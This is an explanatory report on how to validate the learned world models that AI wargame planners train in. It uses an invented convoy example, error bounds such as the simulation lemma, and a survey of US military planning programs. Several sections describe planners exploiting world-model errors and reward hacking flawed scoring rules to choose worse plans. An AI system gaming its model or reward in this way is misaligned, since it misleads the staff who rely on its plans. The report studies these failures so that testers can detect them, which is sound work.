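# Testing the learned world models behind AI planners in simulated wargames

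## Learned world models and the wargame planners that rely on them

Armed forces use wargames to try out plans before carrying them out. Developers now build AI planners that propose moves or whole plans for these games, and some learn by playing the same kind of game thousands or millions of times and shifting towards whatever scored well. Military simulations often run too slowly to supply that many games. Developers can instead let the planner practise on the predictions of a *world model*, a neural network that learns from records of past games to predict what happens next. The planner's advice then depends on how accurate those predictions are, so anyone deciding whether to accept such a system needs a way to test both the predictions and the advice.

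### Wargames, simulations and the demand for speed

People make the decisions in a wargame. US joint doctrine has staffs work through cycles of action, reaction and counteraction to find a plan's weak points, as summarised in Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*. *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, by Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, describes the traditional form at the US Naval War College. Players write orders for their forces, adjudicators acting as subordinate commanders carry out the orders, and experts judge how each fight ends before the next turn. Winning matters little; a *Scientific American* correspondent who watched officers at the Army War College in 1914 wrote that they played "to get results and experience" (quoted in War Room, 2026).

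In a constructive combat simulation, software rather than human players controls the simulated crews and equipment on both sides, following rules that an analyst wrote beforehand. A widely used American example is AFSIM, the Advanced Framework for Simulation, Integration and Modeling. According to the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *Generative AI Wargaming Promises to Accelerate Mission Analysis*, an analyst typically writes down how each platform should behave, codes that into AFSIM and studies the output. The analyst can run the same battle a thousand times with different random draws, which would be impractical with human players.

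In many wargames, people now give the orders and a simulation works out the results. Simulation fits awkwardly into these games. Global 21, a Naval War College game with more than 700 participants, used it to help determine which ships each side could find and track. Compton and colleagues report that the turn-by-turn format was never designed for such heavy computation, and that the new tools needed more computers, specialists and floor space.

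The other complaint is that wargames are too slow. Older Air Force wargames took 12 to 18 months to execute, according to slides in the U.S. Air Force's *Department of the Air Force AI Strategy Fast Follow-Project WarMatrix*. In November 2025 the service asked industry for something much faster. DefenseScoop's *Air Force aiming to turbocharge wargaming with AI* reports that the request mentions simulation at up to 10,000 times real time, which would run a day of fighting in under nine seconds. The request also mentions summaries for commanders drawn from millions of possible branches, and opponents trained by reinforcement learning.

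Most planners that learn by practice use reinforcement learning. The planner acts, receives a score and adjusts, with no worked examples to copy, and it needs a great many games to become skilled. Black and Darken (2025), in *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach*, note that the method works in small combat simulations but often performs poorly in larger ones, partly because it needs so much practice. They therefore experimented in Atlatl, a hexagon-board simulation that the Naval Postgraduate School deliberately kept simple so that games run quickly. Others speed up the simulator's clock. Developers who use a learned world model instead keep the detailed simulator as a source of data and train a network to imitate it in a fraction of the running time. This gains speed without simplifying the rules by hand, but the network introduces simplifications of its own, which nobody has recorded or can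 identify by inspecting it.

### An invented example: the convoy crossing

This example is invented. A planner has to get a supply convoy across contested ground. A game lasts 40 steps and scores 1 if the convoy arrives and 0 if the enemy destroys it. The developers trained a world model on the logs of 20,000 games played in a *trusted simulator*, a hand-built simulation that is slower than the world model but whose results the testers accept as the better guide. The simulator takes 10 minutes to play one game. The unit also has records of 12 live exercise runs that are similar enough to the crossing to compare with it, and a plan its own staff wrote, which the convoy will follow if the planner is no better.

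World models are appealing because they can generate practice games much faster than the simulator. The 20,000 logged games took 200,000 minutes to play, which is 139 days on one machine or about a day and a half on a hundred. That is acceptable for something done once. But a planner might need a million practice games, which would take the simulator 19 years on one machine or more than two months on a hundred. If the world model generates a game in a tenth of a second, one machine can finish the million in 28 hours.

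### From logged games to a plan

The *state* sₜ describes where the convoy, its escorts and the enemy are at step t, and what the convoy and escorts have lost. The *action* aₜ is what the planner orders at that step, such as a road, a speed or a halt. A *policy* π(a | s) gives the probability that the planner orders action a in state s. The simulator's rule P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) gives the probability of each possible next state, and the world model, written P̂, is a learned copy of that rule. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives the same definition in general form, as a mapping from a state and an action to a probability distribution over future states. It has to be a distribution because the same order can lead to different outcomes. For example, an enemy patrol may or may not notice the convoy as it passes.

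**Logging.** An earlier policy, such as scripted units or random variations on the staff plan, plays the games. Each step produces a record of the state, the action, the score and the next state. If every convoy game runs to its end, 20,000 games produce 800,000 records. The policy that chose the moves also determines the log's *coverage*, the range of states and actions it represents well. For example, if no convoy took the riverbed, the log has no records of what happens there.

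**Fitting the model.** Developers adjust the network until P̂ gives high probability to the next states in the log. In the same way, they fit a reward predictor r̂(s, a) to the recorded scores, and usually another predictor for whether the game ends. This is ordinary supervised learning, because the log contains the right answer for every prediction.

**Training in imagination.** The simulator now drops out. Starting from a recorded state, the planner picks an action, the world model draws a next state, and that prediction becomes the input for the following step. Forty steps of this make one *rollout*, a complete imagined game. The reward predictor scores it and the planner adjusts its policy. What the planner tries to raise is the *value* of its policy in the model, which is the average total score over many rollouts:

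V_model(π) = average of r̂(s₁, a₁) + r̂(s₂, a₂) + … + r̂(s₄₀, a₄₀), with each sₜ₊₁ drawn from P̂ and each aₜ from π.

In the convoy game, points are awarded only for arrival, so V_model(π) is the predicted probability that the convoy gets through. This stage adds no new facts about the enemy or the ground, no matter how many games the planner plays.

After training, developers freeze the policy. A staff officer then enters the actual situation, and the planner returns a plan. Some planners skip the training in imagination and instead search at the moment of decision, trying many action sequences in the world model P̂ and returning the best. They depend on P̂ as heavily as planners trained in imagination do.

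The world model trains on recorded data, and only the planner trains in imagination, though people often merge the second and third steps and speak of a world model that "trains in imagination". Dreamer, a well-known family of agents in robotics and video-game research, has the same division. *When in Doubt, Think Slow* (Benfeghoul, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes how DreamerV3, the third version of Dreamer, learns a world model from direct interaction with its environment and then trains two other networks entirely on imagined games. The actor network picks the actions, and the critic network estimates how well things will go from a given state.

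The division matters to a tester because the two parts fail differently. The world model can make inaccurate predictions. The planner can make the problem worse because it searches for the highest-scoring plan, whether the score comes from a good route or from an error in the model. If P̂ wrongly makes the riverbed safe, the planner will tend to send the convoy there. This is usually called *model exploitation*, which means that the planner chooses a worse plan because of an error in the world model. Dreamer has some protection because the improved planner returns to the environment, and the new records correct the model in the places the planner now visits. The invented convoy planner has no such protection because its log stopped growing at 20,000 games.

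Some systems called "world models" would be little use to a wargame tester. Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 work on agents that practised inside a learned environment set the modern pattern, but much of the recent literature concerns networks that generate video. Wang and colleagues, who work at the Academy of Military Sciences in Beijing, compared 200 publications with what a traditional simulator offers. Only 6 of the 163 that presented an actual system let a user query the state of individual objects, or physical quantities, while the model was running. Someone testing a convoy scenario needs to know how many trucks are left at step 25, and a realistic image of the road does not provide that number. A model trained on logs of unit positions and losses can provide it if its developers have the model predict those quantities and keep them accessible.

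### Two gaps between practice and combat

A plan's score in the world model can differ from its fate in the field for two quite separate reasons. The world model may copy the trusted simulator badly, and the trusted simulator may represent combat badly. Write V_sim(π) for how well the policy does when testers run it in the trusted simulator, and V_real(π) for how well it would do in a real crossing. Then

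V_model(π) − V_real(π) = [V_model(π) − V_sim(π)] + [V_sim(π) − V_real(π)].

V_model is the plan's *imagined value*, and V_sim is its *replayed value*. The first bracket is the gap between the world model and the simulator, and the second is the gap between the simulator and combat.

Testers can measure the gap between a world model and its simulator more precisely by running more replays. A hundred replays of a convoy plan take under 17 hours on one machine. The gap between the simulator and combat is harder to measure. The convoy testers have only 12 live runs, so a single extra loss changes the arrival rate by more than eight percentage points, and those runs are exercises, which only approximate combat.

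Making a world model match its simulator more closely does not correct the simulator's errors about combat. A world model trained only on simulator games can at best reproduce the simulator, including its mistakes, and a planner trained on a perfect copy will still exploit those mistakes. The world model's errors and the simulator's errors can also have opposite signs. If the world model overestimates the convoy's speed and the simulator overestimates enemy sensors, the imagined value of one plan may be about right by luck. The next plan may depend on speed and hardly at all on concealment, in which case its imagined value will be too high.

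### What is public about current systems

No published description of the US systems below mentions a planner that trains in a learned world model. Most name a hand-built simulation, some also name a language model, and several do not rule out a learned world model. Learned world models exist for games that resemble war. StarWM covers the strategy game StarCraft II, and one air-combat agent builds on Dreamer. These are research systems, and nothing in the public record shows a fielded military planner using such a model.

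The fullest account of a planner that learns by practice comes from the US Military Academy at West Point. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026), presented in November, describes a tool meant to help junior leaders plan an attack within hours. The planner has no learned world model and practises directly in RIDE, a hand-built military simulation package that works with the Unity game engine. A squad of about ten soldiers had to destroy an enemy squad of the same size in a digital copy of a training village at Fort Irwin, California. Corbett used a desktop computer costing $4,000 to $5,000, because a small unit could plausibly have one, and allowed six hours for an answer. With RIDE running at 50 times normal speed, the standard version used up its allotted steps in 3.8 hours, or about eight days of simulated fighting, but the squad never destroyed the enemy. Four variants of the training set-up also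 finished within the limit, and none reached a ratio of kills to losses that would count as success.

In that experiment, the standard version levelled off at an average reward of 7.75 without killing anyone. Corbett attributes the failure to the planner settling early on routes that were only locally good. The reward scheme could explain why. Every decision that brought the squad nearer the enemy earned 0.002 points and a game could last 5,000 steps, so if the squad decides at each step, approaching alone can earn up to 10 points, twice the bonus for wiping out the enemy unit. A faster substitute for RIDE would have let the planner practise more, but with the same scoring rule. Corbett instead proposes starting the training from the leader's own plan, which has not yet been tested.

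RIDE also illustrates the gap between simulator and combat. Its soldiers cannot enter buildings, take cover in them, or call for artillery. A world model trained on RIDE games would therefore learn to predict village fights in which soldiers never use the buildings.

WarMatrix, the U.S. Air Force's new wargaming environment, takes its combat results from AFSIM. The Air Force's slides also show a module that generates courses of action using game theory and reinforcement learning, and a language-model tool called MAGE for research, planning and analysis. The slides do not identify the environment in which the reinforcement-learning module trains, which a tester would need to know. The Air Force first used WarMatrix in a two-week wargame with more than 150 participants that ended on 27 March 2026. Its announcement, *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability*, describes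 physics-based modelling as an aid to adjudication and stresses that human judgement remained central.

GenWar, a generative wargaming project at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, uses language models to do work that people used to do. The laboratory built a scenario with two friendly players and one enemy, any of whom can be a person or a language model, and connected it to AFSIM. It expects this approach to cut the time needed to plan and run a wargame from months to as little as a few days. The language model chooses a player's actions and AFSIM computes the results, so again no learned model replaces the simulation. A tester of GenWar would worry about whether the language models behave like real commanders, which is a different problem from an inaccurate P̂.

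*Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) describes a Marine Corps tournament of online games, scheduled from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027, in which service members play against a planner built by the company Strategy Robot. The games run in Command Professional Edition, an existing simulation, and a language model helps players review their decisions afterwards. According to the Marine Corps announcement, the planner uses "computational game-theory techniques". It is not public whether it also learned a model of the game to look ahead.

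Least is known about Ender's Foundry. Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) lists it among seven "pace-setting projects" that the Pentagon launched in its January 2026 AI strategy. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which leads the projects, describes it in one sentence, as a way to accelerate AI-enabled simulation and the feedback between developing simulations and using them. That could mean learned world models, faster hand-built ones or both. The best hint comes from *DISCORD*, a DARPA research programme that implements Ender's Foundry. In its solicitation, as reproduced by the contract-tracking site Govly, DARPA asks for "online dynamics learning", meaning software that learns how a situation changes while it is changing.

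The US military is already buying planners that learn. Smack Technologies, a Texas start-up, sells a planner called Omega that proposes which targets to strike, with what and in what order, over weeks or within seconds. Its chief executive told Military Times (*Defense startup's AI aims to make every munition count*, 2026) that people sometimes need a month to build the longest of these plans, and that commanders adjust what Omega produces. CNA reported in August 2026 that the company had won prototype contracts from the Joint Fires Network and the Marine Corps Warfighting Lab. In October it reached an agreement with US Special Operations Command worth up to $7.5 million. According to the company, as reported in *Smack Technologies lands new deal for AI prototype to enhance joint military campaigning* (Vincent, 2026), the technology combines many small models, uses methods from classical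 planning to deep reinforcement learning, and gives an outside language model a narrow role. The company also says that it checks new data before any model learns from it. It has not said whether its reinforcement-learning models trained in a hand-built simulator, in a learned one or on recorded operations.

*National Security and Policy Implications of World Models* (Tran, 2026) examined DoD Manual 5000.101, which governs operational testing of AI-enabled systems in US defence acquisition. The manual requires testers to try the finished system under adversarial conditions. It does not require anyone to show that the simulated world in which the system trained was trustworthy, so a buyer who wants to know will have to ask.

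## Stating what the planner is for and how much error that use allows

Developers may answer a buyer's questions about a world model with a single figure, such as 98% accuracy. That figure means little until someone has written down what the planner is for. Suppose the convoy's world model overestimates the chance of arrival by 0.15 for every plan. Staff can still identify the better of two routes, because the error cancels in the comparison. But the error could mislead them when they decide whether to send the convoy at all, because a true chance of 0.55 would appear as 0.70.

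### Writing the intended-use statement

The most useful guidance comes from people who simulate physical systems. Jakeman, Barba and colleagues (2025) make 16 recommendations in *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning*, starting with defining the model's purpose. They also ask modellers to specify the conditions under which they will check the model (the validation domain) and those under which they will use it (the application domain). In their running example, modellers check a model of Greenland's Humboldt Glacier against changes early this century in its grounding line, where the ice starts to float, then use it to predict the glacier's mass in 2100, for which nobody has data. Similarly, the convoy testers have 20,000 simulator games for training and 12 exercise runs to check against, but no records of the real crossing.

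A model's purpose also determines where it has to be accurate. Jakeman and colleagues point out that a model used to search for a good design needs accurate predictions only along the path the search takes, whereas one used to assess risk must predict well across many conditions. A planner is a kind of search, but testers cannot easily limit their tests to its path, because they cannot know the path in advance and it depends partly on the model's errors.

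A planner returns a plan whether or not anyone has checked it for the situation at hand. In its standard for models and simulations, NASA (2024) distinguishes a model's *limits*, which bound the inputs for which it functions at all, from its *domain of validation*, the region where its output compares well with the referent (whatever the testers compare it with). For military simulations, DoD Instruction 5000.61 (2024) defines validation relative to a "specific intended use".

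A good statement also covers the decision the model will inform and the other information that will be used with it. NASA (2026), in the handbook that accompanies its standard, ties the need for rigour to how much the model influences a decision and how serious the consequences are. The US Food and Drug Administration proposes a similar scheme in its draft guidance on AI in drug development. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the agency asks developers to state the question, what they model, the outputs, and what other information they will use with those outputs.

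For the invented convoy planner, a statement could read:

> The planner proposes a route, speeds and halts for one supply convoy crossing the mapped area by day. The enemy is one patrol company that behaves as scripted in the trusted simulator. Staff will replace their own plan with the planner's only if doing so raises the predicted chance of arrival by at least 0.10. They have one hour and one computer. An officer who knows the ground must review the route before the convoy moves. Nobody may use the planner at night, for several convoys at once or against aircraft.

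The sentence about the enemy is easy to omit, but it matters because the world model learns the enemy's behaviour along with everything else. An enemy who fights differently therefore changes the environment the model has to predict. The time limit matters because the simulator takes ten minutes to play a game. In an hour the staff can replay a plan only six times, which is far too few to estimate a probability, so they must rely on imagined values and the officer's judgement. With a day and a hundred computers, they could play 14,400 games and check every proposal before adopting it. An inaccurate world model would then mostly cause the planner to miss good plans.

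The 0.10 margin determines how much error is acceptable. If both imagined values are within 0.05 of their replayed values, the difference between them is within 0.10 of the replayed difference. A proposal with an imagined advantage of at least 0.10 therefore cannot do worse than the staff plan in the simulator, though it may do no better. To be sure of gaining at least 0.10, the staff would have to require an imagined advantage of at least 0.20.

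This tolerance covers only the gap between the world model and the simulator. If the staff reserved 0.03 of the 0.05 for the simulator's own errors about combat, the world model would have 0.02 left. The 12 exercise runs could not show whether 0.03 was enough.

### From error per step to error in a plan's value

Developers often measure a world model's error one step at a time, while the staff's tolerance applies to a whole game of 40 steps. A result known as the *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, connects the two. It needs a measure of how far apart two sets of predictions are. For a given state and action, the simulator assigns probabilities P to the possible next states and the world model assigns probabilities P̂. The *total variation distance* between them is

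TV(P, P̂) = ½ × the sum over all next states s′ of |P(s′) − P̂(s′)|.

If the simulator gives a patrol a 0.30 chance of spotting the convoy, the world model gives it 0.28, and nothing else is uncertain, the distance between the two distributions is 0.02. They overlap on the other 0.98 of the probability.

Suppose the distance is at most e at every step, and the same policy plays one game in the simulator and one in the world model. The two games are linked by a *coupling*, which makes their random draws agree as often as possible.

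1. Both games start in the same state. They follow the same policy, so they can take the same action.
2. The two distributions over the next state overlap by at least 1 − e. The draws can therefore put both games in the same next state with at least that probability, while each game on its own still follows its own rule.
3. While the games remain in the same state, the same argument applies to the next step. After H steps they are still identical with probability at least (1 − e)^H.
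4. Identical games earn the same score. Games that have separated can differ by at most 1, because every score lies between 0 and 1.

It follows that

|V_model(π) − V_sim(π)| ≤ 1 − (1 − e)^H.

This bound applies when the score is read correctly from the game, and any error in the reward predictor adds to it. For the convoy, H is 40 and the right-hand side must not exceed 0.05, so e can be at most about 0.0013. This means the world model may misplace no more than about one part in 780 of the probability at each step. With an error of 0.005 a step, the plan's value could be wrong by up to 0.18, which is more than the advantage the staff are looking for. If "98% accuracy" means an error of 0.02 a step, the value could be off by up to 0.55.

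A simple mistake can produce errors this large. Suppose a road is safe in the simulator, but the world model gives it a 1-in-200 chance of a fatal ambush at every step. The simulated convoy always arrives, while the imagined one survives all 40 steps with probability 0.995^40, or 0.82. The error is exactly the 0.18 that the formula allows. It gets that large because the mistake at every step lowers the predicted chance of arrival. Mistakes in opposite directions would partly cancel.

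Much of the literature uses a different set-up, with no fixed end and a reward between 0 and 1 at every step. A reward t steps ahead counts for γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1, so a plan's value can be at most 1/(1 − γ). Researchers call that number the *effective horizon*, since it is roughly how many steps ahead the planner cares about. If each reward prediction is off by at most ε_R, the original lemma limits the error in value to

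ε_R/(1 − γ) + γe/(1 − γ)².

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, replaced this with a smaller limit:

1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − e)).

The usual proof of the older formula allows the model to misplace a further e of the probability at every step, even after the total exceeds 1. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the two distributions still overlap. As in the coupling, each step keeps at least a fraction 1 − e of that overlap. With γ = 0.99, e = 0.02 and perfect reward predictions, the old formula allows an error of 198, although no plan can be worth more than 100. The new formula allows 66. Lobel and Parr also construct a two-state game in which the error reaches the new bound, so the bound cannot be tightened further.

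The improved bound barely changes the tolerance for the convoy game, because at small errors it nearly equals 40 times e. The scoring rule matters more. Lobel and Parr also give a bound for games of fixed length with a reward at every step. With 40 steps and e = 0.005, it limits the error to 3.7 out of 40, or 9%, because the error doesn't affect rewards earned before the two games separate. The convoy game awards its only point at the end, when the games have had the most time to separate, so its limit is twice that percentage.

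Lobel and Parr also bound the loss when a planner finds the best plan in the world model and carries it out in the true environment. If the model's estimate of every plan's value is off by at most b, the chosen plan falls short of the truly best one by at most 2b, because the model may undervalue the best plan by b and overvalue the chosen one by b. With the convoy's tolerance of 0.05, a planner that searched perfectly would choose a plan at most 0.10 worse than the best.

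### The error must be small wherever the planner goes

The second step of the coupling requires the error to be at most e at every state the two games reach together, under whatever plan the planner proposes. A low average error in the log does not guarantee this. Suppose the convoy's world model is perfect everywhere except in the riverbed, where it is completely wrong, and the riverbed accounts for 0.1% of the log's records. The average error is then 0.001, which is within the tolerance of 0.0013, but a plan that uses the riverbed can still have an imagined value of 1 and a replayed value of 0.

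Testers could not realistically check the condition state by state either. Suppose the world model rules out some event, such as an ambush at a particular bend. Testers would need about 2,300 draws from that one state, with no ambush in any of them, to be 95% sure that the probability of an ambush there in the simulator is below 0.0013. At 15 seconds a step, that would take nearly ten hours.

Total variation can also be too strict. If the simulator puts a truck 412 metres along the road and the world model puts it at 413, the two predictions do not overlap, so the distance is 1, the maximum. Testers can group positions into larger areas, provided the grouped state still contains everything that affects what happens next. A truck one metre further on is usually no better or worse off, which suggests judging the model by its effect on plans.

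### Accurate values instead of accurate predictions

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a standard that ignores irrelevant detail. They start from a calculation that many planners repeat, which adds the immediate reward to the value of wherever the action leads:

T_π v(s) = average of r(s, a) + γv(s′), with a drawn from π and s′ from the model.

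Here v is any function that assigns a value to each state. Given a set of policies and a set of such functions, two models are *value equivalent* if this calculation gives the same answer in both models for every policy and function in those sets.

Suppose the enemy patrol goes north or south with equal probability in the simulator, and the staff plan succeeds with probability 0.7 either way. A world model that always sends the patrol north is badly wrong about the patrol, with a total variation distance of 0.5 from the simulator's distribution, but it still gives the staff plan its correct value of 0.7. Suppose the planner then proposes a southern route that succeeds with probability 0.9 if the patrol is in the north and 0.3 if it is in the south. The route's true value is 0.6, but the world model gives it a value of 0.9. The planner would replace the staff plan with a worse one because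 of an error that did not affect the staff plan's value.

Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of acceptable models shrinks as policies and functions are added, until only the true model remains. In a game with 10 states and 3 actions, 3 suitably different policies and 10 suitably different functions are enough to identify the true model. They also show that fitting a model to give the observed next states high probability can miss a value-equivalent model, even when the chosen type of model includes one. The convoy's developers fitted their model this way, so they cannot assume they got the values right.

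The follow-up, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), gives a version closer to what a tester wants. It drops the separate set of functions and requires only that the model give every policy in the set its true value. For the convoy, that means V_model(π) = V_sim(π) for every plan π the planner might return.

MuZero, which reached superhuman strength in Go, chess and shogi, comes close to this approach in practice. Its training compares predicted rewards, values and policies with targets, but never compares the predicted next state with anything (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026). *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested how well the resulting models evaluate policies, using 30 agents trained on each of two simple control tasks, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, and 20 trained on the video game Breakout. The models were generally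 too inaccurate to evaluate policies, and became less accurate the further a policy departed from the one that had collected the data. MuZero still worked partly because its search favours actions that its policy network already rates highly, where the model is more accurate.

These were video games and control tasks with no chance events, so the size of the errors does not carry over to wargames. The pattern is still a warning, because a planner is most useful when it finds something the logged games did not contain. Value equivalence also has a practical drawback. A model trained only to predict values does not have to represent how many trucks are left at step 25, so testers may have nothing to compare with an exercise record.

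### When the world model ranks plans in the wrong order

A planner that only has to pick the best plan can tolerate wrong values if they leave the plans in the right order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), published in May, turns this into a formal standard. Two models of an environment are *exploitable*, for a given set of policies and a given reward, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

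V_sim(π) > V_sim(π′) but V_model(π′) > V_model(π).

The staff plan and the southern route are such a pair. The definition requires only that a pair exist, even though a planner may never find it. The constant overestimate of 0.15 creates no such pair, even though it makes every value inaccurate.

The paper's main theorem is that exploitable pairs are almost impossible to avoid when the set of policies is large. A policy sets how often the planner takes each action in each state. Unless the policy's value in the simulator and its value in the world model rise fastest when those frequencies change in the same direction, some small change raises the value in the world model and lowers it in the simulator. The world model then wrongly ranks the new policy above the old one.

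The directions could coincide by chance at one setting of the dials, but if they coincide throughout even a small region, the two models must rank all policies identically. This is because a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in the dial settings, and the values of such a function in a small region determine it everywhere. The theorem therefore has exceptions only when the models rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Considering only nearly optimal policies, or only policies that almost always take the same action in a given state, does not help, because each of these sets still leaves room for small turns of the dials in every direction.

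The paper adapts earlier work by Skalse and colleagues on *reward hacking*, in which the planner exploits a flaw in the scoring rule. Any case of model exploitation can be rewritten as a case of reward hacking, but not the other way around, so a tester who finds no fault in the world model still has to check the scoring rule. For example, suppose the score depends only on which action the planner takes, and each policy being compared repeats a single action whatever the state. A bad scoring rule can still rank those policies wrongly, but errors in predicting the next state cannot affect their ranking.

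A short list of plans is a different case. Skalse and colleagues had shown that, under mild conditions, a finite list of policies always allows an imperfect reward that never reverses the order of two policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that world models have no matching guarantee, but the counterexample is harmless for testers. It is a two-state game with three policies. One policy earns the full reward in both states, another earns nothing in either, and the third earns it in only one. The guarantee fails because every possible model ranks these policies in the same order, which also means there is nothing to exploit.

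For a finite list of plans, if none of the world model's values is off by more than b, any two plans whose replayed values differ by more than 2b must be in the right order. At the convoy's tolerance of 0.05, the world model can put two plans in the wrong order only if their chances of arrival are within 0.10 of each other.

### How far ahead a planner can safely look

Many reversals are too small to matter. The paper therefore also defines a relaxed version, in which two models are *ε-exploitable* only if both disagree about a pair by more than ε:

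V_sim(π) − V_sim(π′) > ε and V_model(π′) − V_model(π) > ε.

The relaxed standard can miss an error that changes the convoy's route. Suppose the riverbed's imagined value is 0.01 above the staff plan's, but its replayed value is 0.30 below. With ε at 0.05, the pair does not count because the imagined values are too close. A planner that took the highest imagined value would still send the convoy down the riverbed. The relaxed standard therefore suits only planners that require a minimum advantage before switching plans. The convoy staff require 0.10, so they would keep their own plan.

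Using Lobel and Parr's bound, the paper derives how far ahead a planner can look before ε-exploitation becomes possible. Let δ be the largest total variation distance for any state and action. With rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, no pair is ε-exploitable as long as the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is at most

H(ε, δ) = ½ × [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the formula gives ½ × (2 + √400) = 11 steps. The paper's two-state example shows why the limit cannot be higher. One state gives 1 point a step, and the other gives nothing and has no exit. In the simulator, action A always stays in the scoring state, and action B leaves it with probability 0.01. The world model swaps the two actions, so its transition probabilities are wrong by 0.01 and the planner always chooses B, the worst available policy. At an effective horizon of 11, always choosing A is worth 11 points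 in the simulator and always choosing B is worth 10. At an effective horizon of 40, the planner loses 11.2 of 40 points, more than a quarter.

For a game with a single score at the end, the coupling bound gives a similar limit. With an error of 0.005 per step, the bound stays below 0.05 for 10 steps. The convoy's crossing takes 40 steps, and the staff cannot judge it from the first 10. They could have the developers train a model that predicts four steps at once, which would cut the number of predictions to 10. That helps only if the error per prediction stays near 0.005, even though four times as much can happen in the period each prediction covers.

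The worst case can be far from what happens in practice. The paper uses policies with one adjustable parameter to compare pairs of models of a three-state game, in which values can reach 10 points. The table gives the largest ε for which each pair is ε-exploitable, next to its theoretical upper bound.

| How the second model ranks the policies | Largest error per step (δ) | Actual largest ε | Guaranteed limit |
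|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.40 | 0 | 7.83 |
| Same order as the first | 0.14 | 0 | 5.58 |
| Partly different order | 0.81 | 0.66 | 8.79 |
| Different order | 0.64 | 4.35 | 8.52 |

The pair with an error of 0.64 has a reversal more than six times as large as that of the pair with an error of 0.81. The size of the prediction error is a poor guide to the damage, because that depends more on which plans the errors favour. The researchers made the model in the second row by mixing the first model with 30% random noise, and it still puts every policy on the dial in the right order.

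### Using worst-case results in a test

Testers should not reject a world model just because it is exploitable in the formal sense. Nearly every imperfect model is, and the theorem gives neither the size of the reversals nor the chance that a planner will find one. It also may not cover the policies a real planner can represent. The proof relies on small policy changes in every direction, but a neural network with fewer adjustable weights than the game has states cannot change its behavior in each state independently. The results also assume a finite number of states and a planner that observes the full state. Wargames have continuous positions and hidden enemies, and the paper leaves both to future work.

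An average error below the tolerance is not enough to justify accepting a world model, because the planner's search tends to find the large overestimates. In *RENEW*, a follow-up to the exploitability paper, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) note that in practice exploitation concentrates where the training data are thin and the model is uncertain. Testers can therefore look there first.

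The simulation lemma is most useful for planning the tests. It shows that errors do the most harm when they go in the same direction at every step, that a score awarded only at the end is the most vulnerable to error, and that a 40-step crossing needs far better predictions than a 10-step one. But the lemma's condition is sufficient, not necessary, so a model that misses the target of 0.0013 may still correctly value every plan the staff care about.

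Jakeman and colleagues recommend that tests of a model used for optimisation measure how far its chosen solution falls short of the true best. The convoy testers cannot know the best plan, but they can compare the planner's proposals with the staff plan in the simulator. With about 385 replays, they can estimate one plan's chance of arrival to within 0.05, with 95% confidence. The replays take 64 hours on one machine, far longer than the staff's single hour, but the testers can easily run them before the system enters service. The result requires no assumption about e, but it applies only to the plans and starting positions they replayed.

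## Choosing what to compare the model with

Replays in the trusted simulator cannot show how well the simulator itself represents combat, so testers also need a referent from outside it. *Achieving Accreditation Utilizing Model Development Indices and Model Description Reports* (Peterson, Neace and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual candidates for a weapon simulation: expert judgement, bench experiments, test data and basic physics. A wargame tester can also use records of past battles and more detailed simulators. The referents that are cheap enough to use freely tend to have the least direct connection to combat.

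### Live runs and exercises

Suppose, in this invented example, that the convoy arrived in 9 of its 12 live runs. Its arrival rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 43% to 95%. The staff want to know whether the planner's route beats theirs by 10 percentage points, but the interval is about five times that wide. They would need about 330 live runs of each plan to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 65% and 75%.

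Missile developers have the same problem, because each live firing may destroy an expensive missile. Peterson and colleagues respond by testing the parts. A single air-launched weapon can have hundreds of model reports on components such as the rocket motor, aerodynamics and sensors, and the programme uses its few test events to address the largest gaps in the evidence. Youngblood and Pace (1995), in *An Overview of Model and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation*, also recommend controlled tests of both a simulation's parts and the whole.

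The 12 convoy runs are much more informative about parts of the simulator. Each run gives only one arrival or loss, but also a transit time and perhaps several sightings by the enemy. If the transit times average 95 minutes with a standard deviation of 8, the 95% interval for the mean is about 90 to 100 minutes, and a simulator that predicts 80 is too fast. Four sightings per run would give 48 detection ranges, though these are worth fewer than 48 independent measurements because sightings in the same run share the weather and the crews. Even with every speed and detection range right, the simulator could be wrong about what a patrol does after it spots the convoy.

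Exercises have their own distortions. *The Base of Sand Problem* (Davis and Blumenthal, 1991), a RAND paper on combat models, describes traditional exercises as scripted and narrow, with so many people and activities that the key issues get lost. An umpire or a laser-scoring system also decides which of the convoy's trucks count as lost, so the arrival rate depends on the scoring rules. If those rules use the same kill probabilities as the simulator, the exercise and the simulator will agree on arrival rates partly because they share an assumption, though this problem doesn't affect transit times.

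### Records of past battles

Battle records contain real losses, and researchers have mostly used them to test the Lanchester equations, which many combat simulations use to calculate attrition. Dinges (2001), in *Exploring the Validation of Lanchester Equations for the Battle of Kursk*, gives the general form:

Blue's losses per day = a × Rᵖ × B^q

Red's losses per day = b × Bᵖ × R^q

B and R are the strengths of the two sides, and a and b measure how deadly each side's opponent is. The exponent p sets how much the number of shooters matters, and q does the same for the number of targets. Three versions have names:

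- In the *square law* (p = 1, q = 0), losses depend only on how many enemies are shooting, which should suit aimed fire.
- In the *linear law* (p = q = 1), they depend on both sides' numbers, as when artillery fires into an area.
- In the *logarithmic law* (p = 0, q = 1), they depend only on a side's own numbers, as they would if disease or desertion caused them.

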